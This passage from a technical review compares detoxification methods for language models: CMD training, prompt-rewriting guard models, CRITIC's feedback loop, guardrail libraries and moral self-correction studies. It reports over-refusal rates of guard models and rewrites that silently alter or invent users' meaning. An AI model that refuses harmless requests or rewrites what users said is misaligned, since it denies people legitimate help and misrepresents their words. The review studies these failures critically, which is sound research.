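One of the paper's examples begins "Jeb Bush finally—f***ing finally—dropped out" of a primary campaign. Plain Alpaca 7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, continued by insulting Bush. A trained version masked the swear word, but the mask also covered the verb "dropped". The model restored "dropped" when it filled the blank, then continued with a remark about Bush's poor performance in the polls. A second trained version wrote "got out of" instead, which also kept the meaning.

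The line about context lets the chain end with a statement that there is not enough context to continue if cleaning removes too much. This is sensible for a prompt such as "When are they going to get those f—", which one trained model reduced to "when are they going to get it". But these statements get very low toxicity scores, so evaluations of the method should count them separately from real continuations.

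### The loss

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. *CMD* adds two of them together:

L = L_CE + L_CL

The first, cross-entropy, teaches the model to reproduce the chain. For a prompt x and a target text with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L_CE = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This part of the loss covers the verdict, the mask, the repaired prompt and the continuation. The model should give each correct token a probability as close to 1 as possible. A correct token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11.

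Cross-entropy has a gap, however. It rewards the target continuation but doesn't distinguish between the alternatives, so a dull wrong word and a slur count as equally wrong. A model can also turn abusive after a perfectly clean prompt. The second term, a contrastive loss, deals with this by pushing the model's output away from toxic continuations of a safe prompt. Contrastive losses usually have a form like this:

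L_CL = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the model's output and a clean continuation, each s⁻ is its similarity to a toxic one, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one toxic continuation. If the output has a similarity of 0.8 to the clean text and 0.6 to the toxic one, the loss is 0.13. If its similarity to the toxic text rises to 0.9, the loss rises to 1.31. The model can reduce this term only by making its output more similar to the clean continuation, less similar to the toxic one, or both.

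This second term trains the generator itself to avoid toxic text. That is separate from cleaning the prompt, so it matters when interpreting the results.

### Results

The revised paper gives these figures for GPT2-XL on held-out prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

| Measure | Before training | With CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, all prompts | 31.10% | 5.50% |
| Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | 80.5% | 17.0% |
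| Perplexity | 41.29 | 30.38 |

This is a large reduction for a method that needs no second model at run time. But about one toxic prompt in six still led to at least one toxic continuation, so an application would need a critic to check the output. Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from the change of prompt, because a continuation of an ordinary, polite sentence is easier to predict than a continuation of a rant.

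The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of toxic and safe prompts, and the revised paper has almost certainly swapped the two counts. It gives 9,000 toxic prompts and 1,000 safe ones, whereas the first version describes one toxic prompt for every nine non-toxic ones. With 9,000 toxic prompts, GPT2-XL's average before training would be at least 0.9 × 80.5%, or 72%, but the reported average is 31.10%. If the counts are switched, the toxic prompts contribute 8.05 percentage points, and a plausible toxicity probability of about 25.6% for the safe prompts accounts for the rest. The same calculation gives about 4.2% for safe prompts after training.

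Given the correction, the headline drop from 31.10% to 5.50% mostly reflects harmless prompts, which usually had nothing to clean. On a test set that was actually 90% toxic, the same model's figure would have fallen from about 75% to about 16%.

Tang and colleagues trained six models in the first version: GPT2-XL, Google's Flan-T5-XL, Alpaca 7B, and LLaMA at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Toxicity fell sharply in all of them, on RealToxicityPrompts and on a collection of prompts for short stories. Model size made little difference to toxicity before or after training. The two versions compute toxicity probability differently, so their figures for the same model aren't comparable. The method also works on a newer model. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on data built with CMD, and the toxic share of its output fell from 26.8% to 14.4%.

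For the first version, nine people also compared outputs side by side. The table shows how often they preferred the model trained with Detox-Chain.

| Compared with | Judged on | Preferred | Not preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | Low toxicity | 41.1% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Untrained models | Relevance to the prompt | 9.3% | 9.3% | 81.3% |
| Untrained models | Fluency | 47.1% | 41.6% | 11.3% |
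| Other detoxification methods | Low toxicity | 37.4% | 21.9% | 40.8% |
| Other detoxification methods | Relevance to the prompt | 10.6% | 5.0% | 84.4% |
| Other detoxification methods | Fluency | 43.7% | 41.5% | 14.8% |

The judges agreed with one another fairly well and confirmed that the training reduces toxicity. They gave much less support to the claim that other methods drift off topic, since they saw no difference in relevance in 84% of comparisons. One reason may be that they compared each pair of systems on only ten randomly chosen samples. If those came from the same test set, about nine of the ten prompts were harmless, and harmless prompts don't create the conflict that Detox-Chain is meant to solve. A better test would have used only toxic prompts.

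### How much of the improvement comes from cleaning?

Tang and colleagues compared CMD with two pipelines that clean the prompt but don't train the generator. If a clean prompt were enough, pipelines that cleaned prompts as well as CMD would produce equally mild continuations.

| System | Toxicity of the cleaned prompt | Maximum toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|
| First untrained pipeline | 0.12 | 0.38 |
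| Second untrained pipeline | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| CMD | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The cleaned prompts were about equally clean, but the untrained pipelines' continuations were roughly twice as toxic as CMD's. The pipeline with the cleanest prompts had the most toxic continuations. Most of the gap between CMD and the pipelines must therefore come from something other than how clean the prompt is.

The contrastive loss may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the first version describes no such term and still reports large reductions. Cross-entropy training also trains the generator to produce mild text, since every target continuation has passed a toxicity check. Gehman and colleagues had already shown that further training on clean text alone halves GPT-2's toxicity probability after harmless prompts.

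Training can also change how a model uses its prompt. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) measured how much each word of the prompt influenced the output of Falcon and RedPajama, two families of open models, before and after detoxification. Ordinary fine-tuning spread the influence more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs, hardly changed it. A fine-tuned model may therefore react less to a single swear word left in the prompt. If the same happens in CMD, part of its benefit does not come from the cleaning steps.

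An experiment could separate these effects by training one model on the full chain and another to write the same clean continuations directly after the original toxic prompts. If the second model did nearly as well, the chain would mostly be an inefficient way of presenting good training data. Until someone runs that test on toxic prompts, it is fair to credit the reduction to CMD as a whole, but not to the chain alone.

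A developer who can use a model only through a company's interface can copy the pipeline but can't train the generator, so they should expect results closer to 0.32 or 0.38 than to 0.18.

### Changing what the user wrote

Cleaning a prompt changes a person's own words, and the person may never find out, whereas a mask-filler that damages a model's output damages text that nobody has seen yet. In several examples printed in the first version of the paper, the change is worse than the original rudeness.

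In one example, the writer asks angrily why it is acceptable for their drunken father to slap them and comment on their weight. The model based on Flan-T5 masked most of the sentence, including the father, the drinking and the slap, which left a garbled question about being told to lose something. The continuation began "i think it's ok". This is an improvement by toxicity score, but the system deleted the writer's description of abuse and then generated text approving of what was left.

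In another example, the writer complains about receiving abuse from "Israel-haters". The cleaning step removed "haters", the word for the people the writer was complaining about, and the continuation expressed gratitude for a warm welcome to Israel. One model turned a hateful prompt about gay people into a statement of liking them. Rap-style swearing about women became a promise that "We can get through this together" in one version and the opening of a pasta recommendation in another.

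These outputs come from small, old models, and a current one would write better sentences. But the chain would still have to predict what the user would have meant if they had been polite, and a wrong prediction is harder to notice when the text is fluent than when it is garbled.

If a prompt is silently edited, users are also likely to mistake the cause of a strange answer and try to fix a sentence that the model never worked from. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the hidden instructions that companies give to chatbots, points out that people may similarly attribute behaviour to the model when those instructions caused it, and then adjust their prompts to suit what they think the model is like.

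Later systems that rewrite prompts are more careful about this. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate guard model that reads each request before the main model does and sorts it into one of four levels, from completely harmless to completely harmful. The guard model refuses the most harmful requests and rewrites those that are probably harmful but unclear. It rewrites harmless requests only to make them clearer, and a developer can switch this off.

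The training reward also discourages the guard from changing the subject. Another model scores the answer to the rewritten request. If the original request was harmless, the score measures how well the answer serves the original wording. If it was borderline harmful, half of the score depends on the original wording and half on the rewritten one. A rewrite that leads to a good answer to a different question therefore gets a low reward. Detox-Chain's loss doesn't discourage this as directly.

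Shen and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 0.0% for their two larger guard models, compared with 7% to 21% for most of the other guard models they tested. But they count an error only when the guard labels a harmless request as completely harmful and refuses it. They don't count unnecessary rewrites of harmless requests, which are the more likely mistake in this setting. Users of such a guard should measure how often it changes harmless prompts and whether the answers still fit the original prompts.

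*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the user's question only to make training data, and the trained model answers the question as the user wrote it. The method deals more with sensitive questions, which models often refuse, than with rude wording. The model first rewrites the question to bring out a legitimate need, under instructions to assume good intent but not to invent any. It then improves its original answer using both versions of the question. Finally, the researchers train the model on pairs of the original question and the improved answer.

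Their guidelines borrow a rule from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that interference is justified only if it prevents harm and nothing less restrictive would. Applied to toxic prompts, this rule would forbid much of what Detox-Chain does. Swearing in a complaint about a neighbour harms nobody if the continuation is polite, so controlling the continuation would be enough.

Before the final training step, a judge model compared the improved answers with the originals on a set of risky questions. With Qwen3.5 27B, it preferred the improved answer 70.1% of the time and the original 3.7%. With Mistral 7B, it preferred the improved answer only 22.9% of the time and the original 55.2%. Manoranjan and colleagues found that the smaller model largely ignored the rewritten question and repeated the pattern of its first answer. The judge rated the two answers as no different in harmfulness for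 nearly all the questions. As with Detox-Chain, the quality of the rewriting depends on the model, so developers have to test it on the model they intend to use.

The effect of a silent edit depends on what the prompt is for. If a developer is generating thousands of sample texts from web fragments, altering a prompt does no harm because nobody wrote it for this purpose. In a writing tool that completes a user's sentence, the original words stay on the page, so a continuation written for the cleaned version has to fit them too. "Parks across my drive" fits after either "a bloody idiot who" or "a thoughtless man who", but a continuation written for "when are they going to get it" won't fit a sentence about people. The tool should check the joined text for grammar as well as toxicity, or show the user the cleaned sentence for approval.

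In a conversation, the user's message is usually a question or a report, and its angriest words may carry the most important information. A conversational system should therefore pass the original message to the model with an instruction to answer politely, then check the answer. If it rewrites the message, it should include both versions, as SHARD does when it improves an answer, and tell the user about the change.

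## Rewriting with feedback from an external tool in CRITIC

A system that cleans the prompt still has to check what the model writes next. It can use the result to block a bad text or to guide the model's next attempt. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) builds a correction loop on the second use. The models learn the procedure in context, and an external tool provides information about what is wrong. The tool is Google Search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for maths problems and Perspective for toxicity.

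### From check to critique

The loop takes a prompt x, a set of worked examples p and a limit of n rewrites.

1. The model writes a first output, y₀, from p and x.
2. The tool examines the current output, yᵢ, and its findings become a written critique, cᵢ.
3. If the critique finds nothing wrong, the loop returns yᵢ.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new version, yᵢ₊₁, from p, x, yᵢ and cᵢ, and the loop goes back to step 2.
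5. After n rewrites, the loop returns yₙ.

For factual questions, the model writes the critique itself after choosing search terms and reading the results. For toxicity, a program writes the critique. It scores the text with Perspective, picks the attribute with the highest score and inserts that attribute and its score into a fixed sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The loop stops when the overall toxicity score falls below 0.10 or after four rewrites.

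That sentence is slightly misleading, because the score estimates how many readers would see an insult, not how insulting the text is. It also doesn't specify which words the model should change.

### The few-shot prompt

The prompt opens with an instruction to write a "healthier, safer continuation" without insults, threats, profanity and similar faults, and not to repeat the previous text. Three examples follow, each containing a toxic continuation, the critique, the original prompt and a new continuation. A backslash marks where the new text starts.

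The examples teach the model to write a new continuation, which need not keep the meaning of the original. In one, the prompt says that a man strangled a fellow resident, and the toxic continuation adds that he did so "last year before hanging himself". The replacement gives only a date. Another prompt attacks genetically modified food, and its toxic continuation warns that the people responsible "will not stop until they have destroyed us all". The replacement praises their "delightful power to create such wonderful food options", which reverses the writer's view mid-sentence.

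The critique in the food example is also wrong, because it reports 54% toxicity of flirtation for text that contains nothing flirtatious. Flirtation isn't among the six attributes that Perspective API lists alongside toxicity on its public page, but the program could still select it. A developer who reuses this prompt should replace the food example and limit the program to attributes that make sense for the application.

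### Two rounds on one example

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour has parked across my drive again, and". The scores in this table are invented.

| Version | Continuation | Toxicity | Highest attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | he's a selfish idiot who deserves a slap. | 0.81 | Insult, 0.78 |
| Rewrite 1 | someone should give him a slap. | 0.44 | Threat, 0.47 |
| Rewrite 2 | I've asked him twice to move the car. | 0.04 | None needed |

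The first draft scores far above 0.10, so the program adds a critique and asks for another continuation. Slightly shortened, the new part of the prompt is:

> Previous toxic text: he's a selfish idiot who deserves a slap.
>
> The previous text has 78% toxicity of insult. Here is a different, non-toxic continuation:
>
> My neighbour has parked across my drive again, and \

The model continues after the backslash. Its first rewrite removes the insult but keeps the slap, so threat becomes the highest-scoring attribute, at 47% toxicity in the second critique. The second rewrite scores 0.04 and the loop stops. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the loop would have stopped at the first rewrite, which still suggests violence.

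### The last rewrite goes unchecked

With a limit of four, the printed algorithm checks the first draft and the first three rewrites. If the third rewrite fails, the model writes a fourth, which the algorithm returns unchecked. Texts that reach this point have already failed four checks, so they need a final check more than any others.

In one example in the paper's appendix, rewriting makes the text more toxic. The prompt is about the Darwin Awards, a joke prize for people who die through their own stupidity, and the continuation mentions a man killed in Belgium. Its toxicity score is 0.339. The first rewrite repeats the text word for word, despite the instruction, and has the same score. The second scores 0.255. The critique then reports 32% toxicity of flirtation, and the third rewrite, which mentions dying "in the most stupid way possible", scores 0.629.

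Gou and colleagues' log gives a score after each rewrite, so their program did measure the last version. Someone who implements the printed algorithm with a limit of three would return the 0.629 text without knowing its score. Fixing this takes one more call to the critic:

1. Save every version with its score, including the first draft.
2. Score the last rewrite too.
3. Choose the version with the lowest score.
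4. Return it if it is below the highest score the application can accept. Otherwise, withhold it.

In the Darwin Awards example, this procedure would return the version that scored 0.255. But the first draft already scored below 0.5, so there was no good reason to rewrite it. CRITIC uses 0.10 as the threshold both for starting to rewrite and for stopping. With a separate, higher threshold for starting, it would not have rewritten this draft.

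Even a run that lowers the toxicity score can produce a bad text. In another appendix example, a man in a news-style prompt covers a police officer with his pistol. The original continuation, in which he threatens to shoot, scores 0.427. In the rewrite, which scores 0.015, he demands that the officer stop following him, and the officer complies. The model has replaced the threat with invented events, which would be a worse fault in a summary of real news than the original toxicity.

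### Results with and without Perspective

Gou and colleagues tested the loop on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), between January and April 2023. They drew 1,000 non-toxic prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts and had each model write 25 continuations per prompt. When the loop ran without the tool, the model estimated the toxicity and named the attribute itself.

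Dist-2 and dist-3 measure diversity as the share of two-word and three-word sequences that are distinct, so higher is better.

| System | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.210 | 0.344 | 13.97 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| With CRITIC | 0.045 | 0.180 | 14.43 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| With CRITIC, no tool | 0.227 | 0.353 | 15.16 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
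| ChatGPT | 0.192 | 0.325 | 14.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| With CRITIC | 0.040 | 0.173 | 15.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| With CRITIC, no tool | 0.223 | 0.339 | 17.33 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

ChatGPT wrote at least one toxic continuation for 192 of the 1,000 prompts. When it revised its continuations using feedback from Perspective, that number fell to 40, a reduction of 79%. Diversity hardly changed and perplexity rose a little. Perspective supplied both the feedback and the final toxicity scores, which favours CRITIC, and no people judged the texts.

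Without the tool, toxicity probability rose to 0.223. With 1,000 prompts, an increase of this size could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the tool-free loop didn't help. But in *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023), other researchers lowered average toxicity from 0.31 to 0.18 with a single step of self-correction without a tool.

Gou and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first two or three rounds on all three tasks, and they note that even one round can bring a significant improvement. Since every round adds a model call and a check, a limit of two or three rounds is a sensible default.

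### Which errors the feedback fixes

Gou and colleagues sorted errors by type only for factual questions and maths, but the maths results help explain when feedback works. ChatGPT wrote programs to solve 1,319 school-level problems and got 363 wrong. CRITIC corrected 117 (32%) of these. It did best when the interpreter returned an obviously unreasonable answer, such as a negative number of people, correcting 57% of those errors. It corrected only 27% of the errors in which the program ran normally but its reasoning was wrong.

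It also broke 41 of the 956 programs that had been correct, which cancelled about a third of the gain. A loop that rewrites text to reduce toxicity carries the same risk whenever it rewrites harmless text, but a toxicity score won't show a lost fact or a changed meaning.

Among 100 cases examined from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each require several facts, false or inconsistent facts made up 36% of the errors before CRITIC and 7% after it. In one in ten of the remaining errors, CRITIC had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In both tasks, the tool gives the model information it lacked, such as a web page or the result of running a program. Perspective gives it much less information, only a score and a category.

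### Score, attribute or another attempt?

CRITIC's improvement on toxicity has at least three possible explanations. The model may use the score to judge how much to change, it may use the attribute to identify what to change, or the improvement may come simply from sampling again whenever Perspective scores a text as too toxic.

Drawing again can greatly reduce toxicity even without feedback. If a model continues a prompt with toxic text 5% of the time, the chance of at least one toxic text among 25 continuations is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. A program could discard each toxic continuation and draw again from the same prompt, up to four times. The final continuation would then be toxic only if all five draws were toxic, which has a probability of 0.05⁵. The chance of this happening at least once among 25 continuations is less than 1 in 100,000. Drawing again would help much less with prompts that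 nearly always lead to toxic text, but CRITIC's test used only non-toxic prompts.

The version without the tool doesn't show whether the written critique improved the rewrites. It replaces Perspective's score and attribute with the model's own, and it also lets the model decide when to stop. If the model wrongly judges a toxic text to be clean, the loop never makes another attempt. The comparison shows only that Perspective was a better critic than these models were with this prompt.

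A better experiment would keep the critic, stopping rule and maximum number of attempts fixed, and vary only what the model receives after a failed attempt.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Fresh draw | The original prompt only |
| Empty feedback | The failed text and a general request to revise it |
| Score | The failed text and its toxicity score |
| True attribute | The failed text, its score and the highest attribute |
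| Random attribute | The failed text, its score and an attribute chosen at random |

The critique would be unnecessary if fresh draws did as well as rewrites given the true attribute. Fresh draws could even do better, because they don't put the toxic text back into the prompt, where the model may copy its tone. If a random attribute worked as well as the true one, the model would be reacting only to being told that something is wrong.

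Gou and colleagues compared feedback with repeated sampling on factual questions. Both methods used the correct answers, CRITIC to revise only wrong responses and the sampling method to pick the best of several new ones. Averaged over three datasets, CRITIC scored 4.5 percentage points higher with text-davinci-003 and 3.3 points higher with ChatGPT. The appendix also gives figures for the open Llama 2 models, though the paper doesn't discuss this comparison. CRITIC was 1.6 points ahead with the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.5 points behind with the 13-billion one, and almost equal with the 70-billion one. The advantage was inconsistent even though the feedback contained evidence from the web, so these results don't justify assuming that feedback made up of a toxicity score and an attribute works better than resampling.

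### The uneven comparison with GPT-2 systems

Gou and colleagues conclude that CRITIC is on a par with the best trained methods. They took the results for those methods from *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which used systems built on GPT-2. GPT-2 started with a toxicity probability of 0.520 and ChatGPT with 0.192, so similar final scores don't represent similar improvements. The older tests also used 10,000 prompts, compared with 1,000 for CRITIC, and an earlier version of Perspective. The perplexities probably aren't comparable either, because Gou and colleagues measured theirs with text-davinci-003.

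Welleck and colleagues trained a second copy of GPT-2 to correct the first copy's output. They trained it on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one more toxic than the other, and favoured pairs with similar wording and a large difference in toxicity. After up to three corrections, the toxicity probability was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for ChatGPT with CRITIC.

This corrector was also used on GPT-3 Instruct, which allows a fairer comparison with text-davinci-003, a later model from the same family. The corrector lowered what appears to be toxicity probability from 0.275 to 0.023, while CRITIC lowered text-davinci-003's from 0.210 to 0.045. The small trained corrector therefore seems to have done better than a prompt. However, it learned from 85,000 prompts, while CRITIC has the advantage of needing no training.

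The same paper has some of the best evidence on whether naming an attribute helps. In one experiment, Welleck and colleagues also gave the corrector the name of an attribute. In training, they named the attribute whose score fell most from the original text to its correction, and in use, the one with the highest Perspective score. Toxicity probability fell from 0.026 to 0.020 and expected maximum toxicity from 0.171 to 0.156. The gain is real but small, since the corrector had already reduced toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.026 without the attribute. A prompted model might depend more on the attribute because it hasn't been trained in what to change.

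### Later tests of feedback against retrying

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) ran one of the missing comparisons on newer models. Their system covers much more than toxicity, scoring answers from 0 to 10 on eight qualities that include safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. They took 426 answers from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that had scored below 7, and gave each method up to three attempts to raise each answer to that threshold.

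| Method | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on the five fixable qualities | Final score | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Same model with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |

Verma and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the system, emphasise the gap between 96.9% and 49.1%, but those two methods differ in the rewriting model as well as the feedback. The first two rows give a fairer comparison. There, feedback added 11 percentage points on all eight qualities and 7 on the five that rewriting can easily improve. The average final score was no higher with feedback, and 21 of the 426 answers got worse. The safety-tuned model passed far more often, but its answers were clearly less useful.

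Research on computer code gives more reason for caution. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models did better with fresh attempts than with repairs based on test results, and that feedback made the smallest models worse. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of feedback in mathematical proof, reviews experiments that compared real feedback with placebo feedback in the same format. One found that the content of real feedback helped with repair, but didn't establish that repair beats a fresh attempt. Another couldn't confirm that the content gave any advantage. These results may not carry over to toxicity, which lacks the exact tests available for code and proofs, but the placebo design would also work for toxicity feedback.

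*CLEAR* (2025) tested a task closer to CRITIC's. It had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo write feedback for OPT-2.7B, a much weaker model, on 1,000 of the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The feedback lowered toxicity, while a one-line instruction to avoid toxic text raised it. This suggests that specific comments can help a weak model. However, the one-line instruction isn't a fair substitute for a baseline that allows several attempts without feedback.

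*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) compares feedback from Qwen itself with feedback from another model, Ernie, on Qwen's 1,000 most toxic outputs. An experiment like this particularly needs a control in which Qwen tries again without feedback. Some of the most toxic outputs are partly due to chance, so a second attempt will tend to score lower for toxicity whatever the feedback contains.

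### Models that cannot act on good feedback

Better feedback won't help if the model can't follow it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested this with requirements that a program can check perfectly, such as an exact word count or a list of words to include. After each failed draft, the program reported every remaining error, and the model could revise up to eight times.

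Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger models didn't always succeed more often, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. When Llama and three other models of 8 to 14 billion parameters revised the same length-controlled drafts, Llama beat each of the others by at least 42 percentage points, so its advantage didn't come from better first drafts.

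Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word, as CRITIC did in the Darwin Awards example. Runs that started repeating themselves were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier conversation changed how often models stopped repeating themselves but didn't reliably improve the final result. A loop that rewrites toxic text should therefore compare each rewrite with all the previous ones. If two match, it can switch to another model or sample a new continuation instead of sending the same critique again.

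The strongest recent models can follow exact revision instructions, but "47% toxicity of threat" is much less specific than "remove six words". Perspective also closes at the end of December, so any new loop will need another critic. A prompted critic could quote the offending phrase and explain the problem, such as "'Someone should give him a slap' recommends violence." That may help more than a percentage, though it needs the same comparison with fresh samples.

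### Guardrail software

Several software packages now include loops of this kind. Guardrails AI's *OnFailActions for Validators* describes what a developer can do when an output fails a check. "Reask" sends the output back to the model with an explanation of what failed, and "fix" changes it with ordinary program code. Another option applies the fix, checks the result, and asks the model again only if it still fails.

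In the documentation's example of a toxicity check, a model returns "damn you!" and Guardrails AI sends back an error message. The sample code puts the whole list of banned words in that message, not just the ones the model used, so the model receives a ruder word that wasn't in its output. The "fix" option deletes "damn" and leaves "you!", which passes the check but is no longer a sensible reply. A better error message would list only the banned words found and state what the reply should still express.

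Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a similar loop that checks answers against a company's written rules rather than for toxicity. The model uses the findings to rewrite an invalid answer, and the system then checks the new answer. If the question is ambiguous, the system asks the user to clarify it. Rechecking rewrites and asking for clarification would both suit a toxicity loop, since the first catches a bad final rewrite and the second avoids guessing at the user's meaning.

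Mellea, an open-source library, retries with feedback until an output meets its requirements or the loop runs out of attempts. According to its documentation, the probability of success approaches 1 as attempts increase. This holds if each attempt has a reasonable and independent chance of success, but not if the model keeps repeating itself. Qwen3 1.7B met only 1.5% of Jiang and colleagues' exact-length requirements after eight revisions.

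IBM's sample code in a workshop exercise for the library prints a warning and returns the first draft if every attempt fails. This is harmless for an email that breaks a formatting rule, but in a toxicity loop it would give the user text that the critic had already rejected. A developer who adapts the code should make it withhold the text instead.

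## Asking the model to correct itself without a tool

CRITIC depends on a critic outside the model. When Gou and colleagues removed that critic and had the models judge their own text, toxicity rose slightly. Other researchers, however, have lowered toxicity by doing little more than asking a model to try again. In this method, called intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its output on a general instruction, with no outside information about what is wrong. It is the easiest correction loop to build because it needs no classifier or second model. Researchers disagree about whether it works, partly because they use the same name for different procedures.

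### Reducing bias with an instruction

The optimistic view goes back to Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested Anthropic models for stereotyping and discrimination, but not for toxicity. The models had 810 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on human preferences.

One of the benchmarks, BBQ, contains questions that can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers added one sentence to each question: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The largest model's bias score fell by about 43%, and by 84% when the model also wrote out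 how to avoid stereotyping before it answered.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. Their pronoun test is better evidence for a threshold than BBQ, on which smaller models had almost no measured bias to correct. Without an instruction to avoid bias, models of every size tended to choose pronouns that matched the share of women in an occupation (a correlation of about 0.6). The instruction weakened this tendency only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, summarise the newer finding that a model with 3.8 billion parameters can self-correct after safety training.

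The instruction could also make a model overcorrect. In a third test, a law professor asked whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. Without the instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones. When told to ignore race and reason about fairness first, it was 7 points more likely to admit Black students.

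In all three tests, the model received the instruction along with the question. The experiments therefore show that a better first prompt can reduce bias, but not that a model can repair text it has already written.

### A fair starting point

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research on self-correction up to May 2024. They found no convincing case of a prompted model improving its answers with its own feedback on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Correction also worked when a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs code, supplied the feedback, or when researchers had trained models to correct their answers, often on more than 100,000 examples.

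In their view, feedback is the bottleneck, because models can usually improve a text when given reliable comments on it but struggle to produce such comments themselves.

One objection to detoxification studies is that researchers often let a model write its first text without any instruction to avoid harm, and ask for harmless text only in the revision. Suppose the average toxicity score is 0.30 with a plain request, 0.20 when the first request asks for polite text, and 0.18 after a revision of that polite text. Comparing 0.30 with 0.18 makes the revision appear to lower the score by 0.12, but a better first prompt alone would have lowered it by 0.10.

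*On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* avoids this problem because its first prompt already asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for non-toxic content. The drop in average toxicity reported earlier was therefore in addition to any effect of that request. After one revision, about 70% of the texts had a lower toxicity score and about 10% had a higher one. In later rounds, the share that got worse increased but stayed below the share that improved.

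This is the best evidence here that a model can reduce toxicity by revising, but the study didn't compare revisions with fresh attempts, and it is unclear which text the program scored. The model had to repeat the prompt in its answer, so in one example an insult in the prompt kept the score above 0.7 through seven revisions, even though the model had correctly identified the offending word. In another, the model wrote a polite sentence of its own and then the required version, which kept the prompt's swearing. The score dropped from above 0.8 to 0.1, which is implausibly low for the version with the swearing. If the program sometimes scored the polite sentence instead, part of the improvement came from leaving out the user's words.

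### Ten rounds of revision

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* tested self-correction by prompting Zephyr-7B, a model built on Mistral 7B, to make its continuation less toxic over ten rounds. The toxicity score fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. On multiple-choice questions about bias, the model reached its best result in the first round.

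To find out why, they examined the model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to non-toxic text. They also measured uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it responds to the same input several times. Polite instructions moved the activations in the non-toxic direction, and uncertainty fell over the rounds. A simple classifier could use the change in the probe's readings between two rounds to predict with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty had risen or fallen. The two are clearly related, but this result doesn't show which one causes the other.

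A stable score isn't necessarily a good one, because a model that keeps returning the same flawed text will also have a stable score and low uncertainty.

The gains were easy to reverse. When the researchers replaced the polite instruction with a demand for more toxic text at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the probe's reading immediately swung towards toxicity, regardless of the earlier rounds. The internal state that the paper calls "irreversible" therefore lasts only until the instruction is reversed. The probe measures activations, and the paper doesn't report how toxic the output became. Even so, an application shouldn't rely on earlier polite rounds for protection if users can add instructions to the same conversation. It is safer to make each revision in a separate call that users can't write to.

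### Polite text around a toxic phrase

An average score can hide problems that are visible in the texts. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) ran ten rounds of self-correction on a version of Mistral 7B without safety training. One continuation reported that US Soccer had suspended the goalkeeper Hope Solo for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". When asked for a less toxic version, the model repeated the whole sentence and added that many people had found the remark insensitive and that Solo had apologised. It added more disapproval in the next two rounds, and the text stopped changing from the fifth round on. The phrase about cowards stayed in the text through all ten rounds. The researchers saw similar behaviour for 87% of 300 randomly chosen prompts.

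Adding polite sentences can lower a text's overall toxicity score without removing the insult. The Solo example is a slightly unfair test of the model, because the sentence reports an insult, and deleting the phrase would remove the reason for the suspension. But the additions are still a fault, because nothing in the earlier text supports the claim about an apology.

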